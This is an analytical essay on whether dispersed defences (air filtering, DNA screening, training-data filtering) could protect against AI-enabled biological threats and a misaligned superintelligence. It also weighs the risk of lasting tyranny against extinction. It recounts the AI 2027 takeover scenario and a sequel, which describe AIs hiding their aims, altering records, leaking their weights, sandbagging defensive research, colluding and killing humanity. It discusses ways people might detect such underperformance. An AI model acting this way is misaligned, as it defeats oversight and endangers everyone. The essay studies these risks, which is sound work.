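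Esvelt thinks the present type of lamp, even if installed everywhere, would probably fail to contain a disease as contagious as measles, because it couldn't clean the air between two people in conversation quickly enough. His most practical proposal aims only to keep society running while the disease spreads. He counts just over 10 per cent of Americans as vital to food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing. A government could stockpile comfortable, reliable respirators for them, and he estimates the cost of equipping a seventh of the population at less than $300 a person. Stockpiled respirators can reach people within days, so the plan avoids the delays of construction, and it doesn't need 99 per cent coverage. But it would leave many other people exposed, and somebody would have to decide who counts as essential.

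He concludes that a civilization "virtually immune to the catastrophic misuse of biology" is possible. This supports the decentralists' premise in the long term, but less so over the next few years, because he was writing about what governments could build, and they have built little of it.

### Mirror life

Buterin concedes that his biological measures don't cover mirror life. The molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them.

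If mirror bacteria could live in soil and water, they would not need to pass from person to person, so calculations about airborne spread would mostly not apply. An office air filter would protect people only while they were indoors. Buterin replies that mirror life could not produce the sudden, complete victory that *AI 2027* describes, and that it is intuitively clearer how to defend against it, but he doesn't explain what that defense would be. His first claim is plausible, since bacteria spreading through the environment would probably take longer than a respiratory epidemic, but the result could still be catastrophic.

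Mirror life is probably the best current example of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", where the main protection is not finding out how to do it. Restraint may be easier here than he feared, because making a mirror organism would take years of work by a few advanced laboratories that depend on grants. Funders can refuse to pay for it, and a government can ban it without monitoring the public. If AI made the work cheap enough for a small group, these narrow controls would no longer be enough.

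### How much AI helped novices in 2025

All these dangers become more urgent if AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on novices. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

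Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, 69 per cent compared with 55, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

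So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 per cent respectively. The experts therefore overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them, which is a good reason to be cautious about alarming forecasts based on exam-style tests.

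The trial has other limits that favour the pessimists. Its participants were mostly students, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Esvelt is mainly concerned about trained people. In 2022 he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the necessary laboratory skills and lacked only the knowledge of which viruses could start a pandemic. A trial of beginners does not test whether AI could supply that knowledge. However, the researchers provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

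Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models were improving quickly. The best open models run about four months behind closed ones, so they had probably matched the models in the trial by the end of 2025. The result is reasonable evidence that the open models of that period gave beginners little help, but it can't settle how much the models of late 2026 help them.

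### Filtering the training data

If a model's help did become dangerous, its developer could withhold the model or try to release one that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The second option matters to decentralists because nobody can recall released weights, and further training soon undoes most safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing documents containing such knowledge from the data before training began.

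The researchers first flagged training documents that contained suspect keywords, about one in twelve. In one version they deleted every flagged document. In another, a small AI classifier reread some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched an unfiltered model on everything else the researchers measured. The safeguard still held after 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards.

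Filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model can still use the missing documents if a user supplies them, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps of further training would not be much harder for anyone able to run 100. They think the real obstacle would be assembling good training material, since the benchmark they used cost over $200,000 to make.

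Filtering therefore helps most against a beginner with no documents and does little against an expert who has them. The models tested were also far smaller than the best open ones, and the researchers leave open whether filtering works as well in larger models, which might infer some of the missing information. Even so, decentralists can adopt this protection without an authority over AI, because each developer can filter its own data. But a single developer who declines undoes much of the benefit, because people who want the knowledge will download that developer's model.

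### A checkpoint outside AI

Esvelt's programme begins with delaying measures, none of which controls AI. He wants an end to government funding for research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, a treaty against the experiments that would confirm this ability, and insurance that makes laboratories pay for catastrophic risks. He also wants every company that makes DNA to order to check each order for known hazards, with free software so that small firms can comply. He estimates that universal screening would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Howard's proposal to secure benchtop DNA printers follows the same logic of guarding the point where information becomes a physical danger.

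Screening would give its operators much less power than licensing AI would. Inspectors would see orders for only one kind of product. A captured agency could obstruct some biologists, but it could not read the public's messages or choose who builds the most capable models. Libertarians might still dislike the treaty, and vaccine scientists would face some delay.

Gaps in DNA screening do more harm than gaps in air filtering. A building without filters adds a little to the average rate of infection, and the protected buildings around it still help. Somebody who wants dangerous DNA will look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening by 90 per cent of suppliers might stop only the careless. Universal screening would require a law in every country with DNA suppliers and some way to press the countries that refuse. That would be a small version of the global enforcement that Bostrom thinks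 a vulnerable world needs.

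## Whether dispersed defences could hold against a misaligned superintelligence

A human group that releases a pathogen or breaks into a network has limited skill and money. A misaligned superintelligence might attack many weak points at once, and it might have helped to design the defences. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin argued, in a reply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), that defence could hold even against such an attacker. Daniel Kokotajlo answered him in detail on the forum LessWrong, where several other researchers joined the discussion.

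In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its system Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has aims its makers did not intend. Safety staff notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials and runs new robot and weapons factories, while DeepCent's AI does the same in China. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both and secretly inherits their aims. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons, activates the weapons with a chemical spray and uses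 drones to kill the survivors. The scenario also has a happier ending, in which OpenBrain slows down in time.

Buterin accepted the timetable for the sake of argument, but objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities hardly change. In the same story, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He wrote that it would be odd if nobody in such a world had a wearable device that could make and inject a treatment for any new infection. Kokotajlo saw no contradiction, because he imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors, so the technologies exist but almost all of them come from misaligned AIs.

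### Three conditions for defence

Buterin thinks air filters, rapid tests and stronger immune defences could stop every existing airborne disease. He adds that such measures would save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
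2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every other country's or city's defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks control could end up either local or centralized. Some countries have a national police command and others have local forces, and governments might now "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American data company. He expects cybersecurity to eventually favour defence, and wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person, could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the pessimists' scenario assumes. However, secure code would protect people only if some of those copies were working for them.

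To defend against persuasion, Buterin wants online life to split into many smaller communities, and he wants people to have loyal AI running on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. One early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He admits that getting such tools to everyone would be very hard on a short timeline. He suggests it might be enough to reach the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

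Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the story in *AI 2027* would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already want to believe that the system is safe, and Agent-5 gives them evidence for it along with much useful advice. An app that spots scams would not help them much. They would need an independent adviser who could notice what Agent-5 leaves out, and Kokotajlo replies that nobody could supply one, because in his scenario OpenBrain has no trustworthy rival with a system nearly as good, and the US government would not trust a Chinese system.

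This part of the scenario does not describe the present market, because an official in late 2026 could ask leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same question. But the best models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies build them, so four reassuring answers might be little better evidence than one.

### Police and body armour

Buterin wants more defence that protects potential victims and less that hunts for attackers. Kokotajlo said this might be the only item on Buterin's list of policy proposals that he disagreed with. He too would prefer protection where it works. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible, and he thinks people should choose between the two approaches case by case.

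Buterin could accept much of this, but the comparison with murder is imperfect because police can overpower murderers, whereas nobody could overpower the most powerful AI in the world after it had turned on people. Any policing would have to happen while it was being built. Kokotajlo's own rule for superintelligence is that the strongest AIs at any time must be aligned, though he thinks the world could perhaps tolerate misalignment in weaker ones. This rule is hard to enforce unless someone can inspect the leading developers.

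Kokotajlo also argues that surviving an attack would not be enough to win a war. He accepts that Buterin's measures might prevent a single decisive strike, and that real events would probably be messier than his own scenario. But even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, France would still face a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, points out that Buterin's condition about local security is meant to prevent one AI from controlling such a force. He doubts that local AI police could match a national AI military, but thinks the American government might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expects it not to, because using several suppliers would slow the country down in its race with China, its leaders would already regard OpenBrain's AIs as aligned, and those AIs would lobby against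 the idea.

### What a few months' lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. *AI 2027* measures this with a multiplier, which compares a company's progress in training methods with what its human researchers would achieve without AI. If a rival is L months behind and the leader's multiplier has been m throughout that time, the rival lacks

L × m

months of ordinary human research. The multipliers below come from the scenario.

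| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Research missing after a one-month lag | After four months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 3 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 10 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 4.2 years | 17 years | 25 years |

The lower rows exaggerate the gap when the leader has only just reached that speed, because its multiplier was smaller in the months before. Still, a delay that hardly matters in ordinary times could amount to decades of research during a takeoff, when AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a six-month lead is probably too big. He fears the stronger AI would think of a strategy its rivals had missed, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures.

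Diminishing returns might limit the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo and his co-authors note that if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days. A rival six months behind could then reach the same ceiling, unless the leader had found a way past it.

The dates in AI 2027 support Tom Davidson's objection that the physical means of a takeover would take years to build. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes about two and a half years later, so a rival six months behind would have roughly two years to respond. Yet AI 2027 also describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of staying in control, because by then the superintelligence, Agent-5, has won the trust of the people who could have shut it down. The leader could therefore gain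 a decisive political advantage long before a military one, if it used its influence to absorb its competitors or have the government close them. Kokotajlo expects a merger of that kind. For a decentralist, keeping a second developer independent may be as important as any physical defence.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and rival closed models took about as long to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one simulated network. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also changed its emphasis. Its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, says that whoever wins the race probably won't have much of a lead. Such short leads support Buterin's argument, though public tests can't show how far ahead an unreleased system is.

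Takeoff speed is much harder to judge. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured rapid progress in cyber tasks, but that is one skill, and the pace is far slower than a year of research every week. A short lead now doesn't guarantee a short lead during a takeoff, when a small advantage in research could compound.

Buterin doubts that superhuman AI will arrive by 2027 and says his arguments become more persuasive the later it comes. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. He and his co-authors have since added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

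### Defences designed by the attacker

Even a long delay might not help if the defences come from the system that people need protection against. Abram Demski argued that in the scenario every important defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If a vaccine or sensor would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

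Davidson replied that an AI that deliberately underperformed might be caught. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was underperforming on purpose, and could train it to stop. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to this much effort, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

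Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent its leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and the company would quite possibly be doing none of them. Few people would take this as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus about what it should be doing. Similarly, a misaligned AI could fund many impressive defensive projects but not the ones that would stop it. Finnveden objected that an AI company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that it would be different if everyone at the company wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

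Davidson's comparison of lists can reveal a missing idea only if human experts can think of it. This limitation is less serious for the defences Buterin recommends most confidently, such as air filters and ventilation, because people designed them without advanced AI. An air filter installed in 2026 would still be trustworthy if a misaligned system appeared in 2030. Defenders could therefore avoid some sabotage by building early, before they depend on systems whose aims they can't check. Demski would still answer that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any that people had prepared for.

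Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research and one of its best-known pessimists, doubted that people would build defences early. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invested massively in defences before the next disaster.

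Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since selected defenders had a powerful bug-finding model before the public did. But they had this head start only because the developer chose to hold the model back. Open-source projects have also been slow to patch the flaws it found, so most of the protection has lagged behind the tool.

### When an attack might fail

Buterin does not claim that people would win cleanly. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The argument is easier to assess with two numbers. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds and gives the AI control of everything, and k the share of the world's resources it expects to control if it stays peaceful. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, and it cares only about its expected share, attacking pays when

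p > k

Suppose Consensus-1 already runs most of the economy and expects to keep 80 per cent of it. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of success would be a bad gamble, so defences that reduced its chances to that level would deter Consensus-1. But if another AI expects its owners to shut it down next month, it would keep almost nothing by not attacking, and an attack with even a 10 per cent chance of success would be worth trying.

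Deterrence works best in the case Buterin describes, where the AI's position is secure. It works badly against an AI that is about to lose its position, and a society with competing developers and alert inspectors would produce more AIs in that situation. Deterrence may also only postpone an attack. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before its betrayal because consolidating its power improves its chances, so defences would have to improve at least as fast as its power to attack.

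### Deals among misaligned AIs

Competition between AIs protects people only if the AIs don't join forces against them. Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would ally with one another rather than with humans. If one AI informed on the others, the plot would fail, and people could offer it a deal through legal institutions that people intend to uphold. AIs plotting a coup would be breaking the law and lying, which would give them reason to distrust one another.

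A simple calculation shows how large an offer might have to be. Suppose three AIs plot together, with a 50 per cent chance of success and an equal split. Each expects 0.5 × 1/3, or about 17 per cent of all resources. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would inform on the others only for more than that. If the value of resources to it rose with their square root, so that each addition mattered less than the last, it would accept anything over

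0.5² × 1/3 ≈ 8 per cent

An AI with modest wants might accept a tiny share of future resources. Davidson relied partly on this possibility, while Finnveden worried about AIs that always want more. Finnveden thought that even if people could prevent a takeover by credibly offering a large share, they would probably fail to do it. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, considered any such bargain worthless, because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence or trust the tools it gave them for checking its promises. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, and that people might not.

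The attack on Hugging Face gave some evidence about cooperation between AIs, because OpenAI's agents worked together although they were supposed to be isolated. This shows that separation can fail on a large scale without anyone planning it. However, the agents came from one company and were working on the same evaluation, so the case doesn't show that AIs with different aims would trust one another. The Chinese open model that reportedly helped Hugging Face contain the attack is a small example of a weaker system helping to defend against a stronger one, as Buterin hopes, though the agents were not fighting for survival.

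### A scenario with closer rivals

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin, and later Davidson, to write a scenario in which defence succeeds. He predicted that they would struggle to explain who builds the protective AIs before OpenBrain's systems start to undermine them. The closest thing to a test is a scenario that Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, published in early 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds a system called Elara-3 that is actually aligned.

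The American government orders Elara-3 and OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4 to examine each other. Elara-3 rightly suspects Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and human scientists can't tell for certain which AI is right. The president shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later publishes its own weights on the internet. More than a dozen countries run it because they fear depending on the United States. Together with the Chinese AI, it gains access to weapons in several countries, estimates a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and tries to provoke a war. When that fails, the two misaligned AIs agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of space.

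People survive in this version partly because there was a second developer, which gives Buterin some support. But the scenario requires one aligned system close to the frontier, which is a demanding condition, and its writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. Open distribution also gives the misaligned AI places to hide. To enforce the peace, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months and heavily monitor people to find secret data centres and laboratories. Decentralists wanted to avoid such controls, but governments impose them here because defence was not good enough.

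The story usefully describes each side's advantages, but it is not evidence about what will happen. The writer chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. An aligned AI can gain people's support and doesn't have to maintain a false account of itself. A misaligned AI can act without permission, and it needs only one field in which attack is easier than defence. Biology may currently be such a field.

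Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, had raised a similar issue in the exchange with Buterin. He thought it mattered more whether people would know how to evaluate alignment in 2028 than whether they could themselves build an aligned system of roughly human ability. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 could have missed a model that was hiding its aims, so developers can't yet identify a trustworthy AI with the confidence Buterin's programme needs.

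### Neither wants a hegemon

Buterin mainly worries that if people build a single aligned AI hegemon and it later becomes misaligned, nobody will have any countermeasures. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, he notes, people's survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. Kokotajlo agreed that it is a mistake to treat such a hegemon as the only path forward. He also agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin's arguments are right.

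Kokotajlo would rather govern advanced AI through international coordination. He called this a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one, and he thinks it could work even if attack generally beats defence. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, answered that any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a binding agreement. *AI 2040* avoids the Council and begins with a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan.

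The AI Futures Project's plan adopts much of the decentralist programme. Governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders can check their work. To discourage cheating, the major powers would accept what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI computers if the deal collapsed. The plan therefore spreads AI widely without relying on hospitals, power grids and air filters to withstand a hostile superintelligence.

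Buterin also wants to slow superintelligence, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most reliable way to do so. He thinks the technologies needed to secure computers would help verify it. The two men mainly disagree about how well dispersed defences would protect people if the treaty failed. Exemptions could weaken both plans, and Buterin expects actors close to the military to push hard for them. If they succeeded, the strongest AI might belong to an organisation that no rival or outside inspector could examine.

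## Weighing lasting tyranny against extinction

Decentralists claim that centralized control is a greater danger than the AI it would restrain. This could mean that a lasting tyranny is more likely than extinction, would be worse, or would be harder to escape. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A tyranny four times as likely as extinction may still be the smaller danger if it collapses after thirty years, and even a very unlikely tyranny may be the larger danger if it never ends.

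The choice depends on how much centralized control would change the risks of tyranny and extinction. Comparing the total risks is also a mistake, because some risk of tyranny exists without centralized control and some risk of extinction would probably remain with it.

### The rule, with invented numbers

In the notation used earlier, control is worth having when

p − q > c × (T / X)

Here p − q is the cut in the probability of extinction, c is the rise in the probability of a lasting tyranny, and T / X is how bad that tyranny would be relative to extinction.

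Suppose control would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent and raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 2 to 12 per cent. Control would then reduce expected harm only if lasting tyranny were less than half as bad as extinction. These numbers are invented only to show how the rule works. In the table, extinction counts as 100 units of harm.

| Harm of a lasting tyranny | Expected harm without control | Expected harm with control | Better choice |
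|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5 | 8 | Control |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| 100 | 12 | 17 | No control |
| 150 | 13 | 23 | No control |

In this example, control raises the chance of some disaster from 12 to 17 per cent, but it is still the better choice if the tyranny would be mild enough. Small changes to the other numbers also reverse which choice is better.

| Change to the example | Cut in extinction risk | Rise in tyranny risk | Control pays if tyranny is |
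|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 10 points | Less than half as bad as extinction |
| The authority has narrow powers | 5 points | 1 point | Less than five times as bad |
| Distributed defence has already cut extinction risk to 6 per cent | 1 point | 10 points | Less than a tenth as bad |
| There is an even chance that capture makes the authority useless | 2.5 points | 10 points | Less than a quarter as bad |
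| The authority prevents as many tyrannies as it causes | 5 points | None | Any amount of harm |

Two people who agree that a lasting tyranny would be exactly as bad as extinction would therefore disagree about control if one imagined an authority with narrow powers and the other imagined one with broad powers. The rule also leaves out disasters short of extinction and the growth and medicine that people lose through delay.

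### How much of the future a tyranny would destroy

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts any outcome that locks humanity into a bad set of futures as an existential catastrophe. These outcomes include extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

A dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting for millions of years. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord counts a temporary dystopia as an existential catastrophe if humanity would afterwards be much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover. If people still had all their earlier chances of success, he calls it only a "dark age".

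80,000 Hours claims that people trapped in a tyranny with very little hope of recovery would suffer a fate as bad as extinction or worse. It adds that if advanced AI systems can suffer, a state could oppress them too, which would greatly increase the number of victims.

People who think extinction is uniquely bad often rely on an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who taught Ord. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because killing the last 1 per cent would destroy humanity's entire future.

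Parfit's reasoning supports the decentralists if a tyranny would last forever, since it too would destroy most of what the future could have been. It counts against them if the tyranny would end. A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of humanity's future that the tyranny occupies, v the value of life under it compared with life in a good future, and d the chance that humanity never recovers afterwards. Then

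T / X = s × (1 − v) + (1 − s) × d

| Kind of tyranny | s | v | d | Harm relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with life half as good as it could have been | 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Permanent, with life barely worth living | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Permanent, with life worse than not existing | 1 | −0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years out of a million, then full recovery | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
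| 1,000 years out of a million, with a 20 per cent chance of no recovery | 0.001 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Almost all the harm in the last row comes from what follows the tyranny, which is the subject of Ord's test. A regime that used up resources, destroyed knowledge or left behind dangerous weapons could do enormous harm even if it eventually fell.

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would get different numbers. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. If a world regime killed the same share and halved the value of everyone else's remaining life, people alive today would lose 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 62 per cent, of what they would lose in an extinction. On this view, a tyranny can be more than half as bad as extinction without outlasting the people now alive, and regimes of that length are more likely than permanent ones. The decentralist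 argument therefore doesn't depend on caring about the distant future, although its supporters often talk about permanent lock-in.

### Regimes fall, but extinct species don't return

The opposing view gives much more weight to reversibility. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) points out that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. A society that regrets choosing control may therefore recover, while an extinct one cannot.

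Suppose a tyranny has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year. It then has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If technology cut the yearly chance of collapse to 0.01 per cent, the regime would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. History gives evidence about the first rate, but only for regimes without advanced AI. In the 80,000 Hours article, Clare accepts that technology could make such regimes last much longer.

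The record is therefore a good reason not to treat every captured regulator as a permanent tyranny, but it is weak evidence that an AI-run state would fall as soon as past regimes did. It also helps to separate the chance of tyranny from the chance of lasting tyranny. If control raised the chance of tyranny by 10 percentage points but only one such regime in five would last, c would be 2 points, and the other 8 would belong in a separate calculation with a much smaller harm. Multiplying the harm of a permanent tyranny by all 10 points would exaggerate the danger fivefold.

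### What people have estimated

80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance that somebody establishes permanent rule in the next century at about 0.3 per cent. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The charity is very unsure of all three numbers, and doubling each would raise the result to 2.5 per cent.

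Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent a century, which is fairly close to the charity's figure.

David Althaus, who has also written about risks from malevolent leaders, thinks the danger is considerably higher if one includes regimes that control a substantial part of humanity's future but not all of it. Clare expects other countries to resist an aspiring world tyrant because its success would be bad for them. Althaus doubts this, since autocracies often cooperate. His objection seems right about partial lock-in, because neighbours have much less reason to fight a dictatorship that never leaves its own territory.

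Estimates of the danger from AI are often far larger. In 2023 Buterin reproduced a chart by Rob Bensinger of MIRI showing how likely various people thought it was that AI would kill everyone or do something almost as bad. Quite a few were placed above 25 per cent, though many of the placements were rough readings of public statements. A permanent dictatorship run by a misaligned AI might count as almost as bad, so part of what people call extinction risk may be a risk of tyranny without a human tyrant.

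If control multiplied the charity's 0.3 per cent risk of tyranny by ten, that risk would rise by about 2.8 percentage points. With the invented 5-point cut in extinction risk, control would do more good than harm unless tyranny were at least about 1.8 times as bad as extinction. On these numbers most people would probably choose control. But the estimates cover the risk of tyranny in general and don't isolate how much an oversight authority would add, which is the number decentralists most need to defend.

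### Ten years' delay instead of a monopoly

Many people would rather not choose between extinction and a monopoly. In Buterin's nine polls, a ten-year delay for everyone beat a monopoly with a decade's head start every time, and in seven of them by at least two to one. He ran each question on three platforms. He admits each poll was small but thinks the consistent results make up for it. However, more polls of his own followers can't remove the selection effect Nielsen noted.

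The polls also don't measure how bad respondents think tyranny is compared with extinction. Nobody had to accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid the monopoly, and the question didn't specify who would enforce the delay. A ten-year worldwide ban on advanced AI would need a way to detect and stop cheating, but respondents may have weighed the dangers of a monopoly against a delay that needed no enforcement.

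Buterin suggested that banning extremely advanced AI research outright, and requiring the models still allowed to be open source, might be more popular than licensing schemes that leave the work to a few approved companies. The open-source rule would make AI less profitable and give people more equal access to it. His prediction about public opinion is plausible, though his later proposals are more cautious.

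### Liability first

In his January 2025 essay on d/acc, Buterin starts with legal liability, because it is general and doesn't require a regulator to predict which models will be dangerous. He had defended SB 1047, a failed California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train, against the charge that it threatened open source. Looking back, he thought a larger flaw was its training-cost threshold, which was already out of date. DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were moving their spending from training to running models.

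He would prefer to hold users responsible, since they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage would want tools that follow instructions closely, which would give developers a reason to build those instead of systems that act on their own. Companies would also have less reason to keep models closed or check customers' identities.

Individual users often can't pay for a disaster, so Buterin would also accept liability for companies that develop AI or run it as a service. He compares this to a tax on control. Someone who releases a model and gives up control of it would owe less than someone who keeps control. Those who keep control could fairly be required to use part of that control for the public's benefit.

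Liability adds almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, because ordinary courts apply it after harm has happened. But it does little directly to prevent extinction, since no one would survive to bring a lawsuit. It is useful because it makes people more careful about smaller accidents, which may or may not come before a large one.

### Then a temporary pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would turn to the emergency pause described earlier, which would cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This claim is hard to test, but the pause would give people a chance to finish defences they have already begun.

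Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorization covering every chip at once. Buterin's essay describes further safeguards.

- The bodies could have to publish their signatures on a blockchain, a shared public record, so that outsiders could check them.
- Inspectors could examine chips at random.
- Having to go online every week for a signature would be such a nuisance that he expects people to resist any attempt to extend the scheme to ordinary computers.
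- Developers would lose little until somebody used the pause, because the chips would run normally.

Buterin contrasts this with a ban enforced by law alone, which governments could gradually weaken with exemptions for their militaries. He also rejects a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that America race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and would rather limit everyone equally.

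Although he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", he relies mainly on the pause if AI is very dangerous. The pause would lower extinction risk only if the signatories recognised when to stop and people used the year or two well.

### Coordination without a hegemon

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer delay. In its plan, American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, the same ten-year delay as in Buterin's polls. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that he wanted the change spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

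Rodriguez and Cox note in a summary of the plan that it aims to keep the arrangement reversible. They add that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Kokotajlo's view, then, an uncontrolled race increases both dangers, and a treaty could reduce both. If he is right, the trade-off in the worked example disappears.

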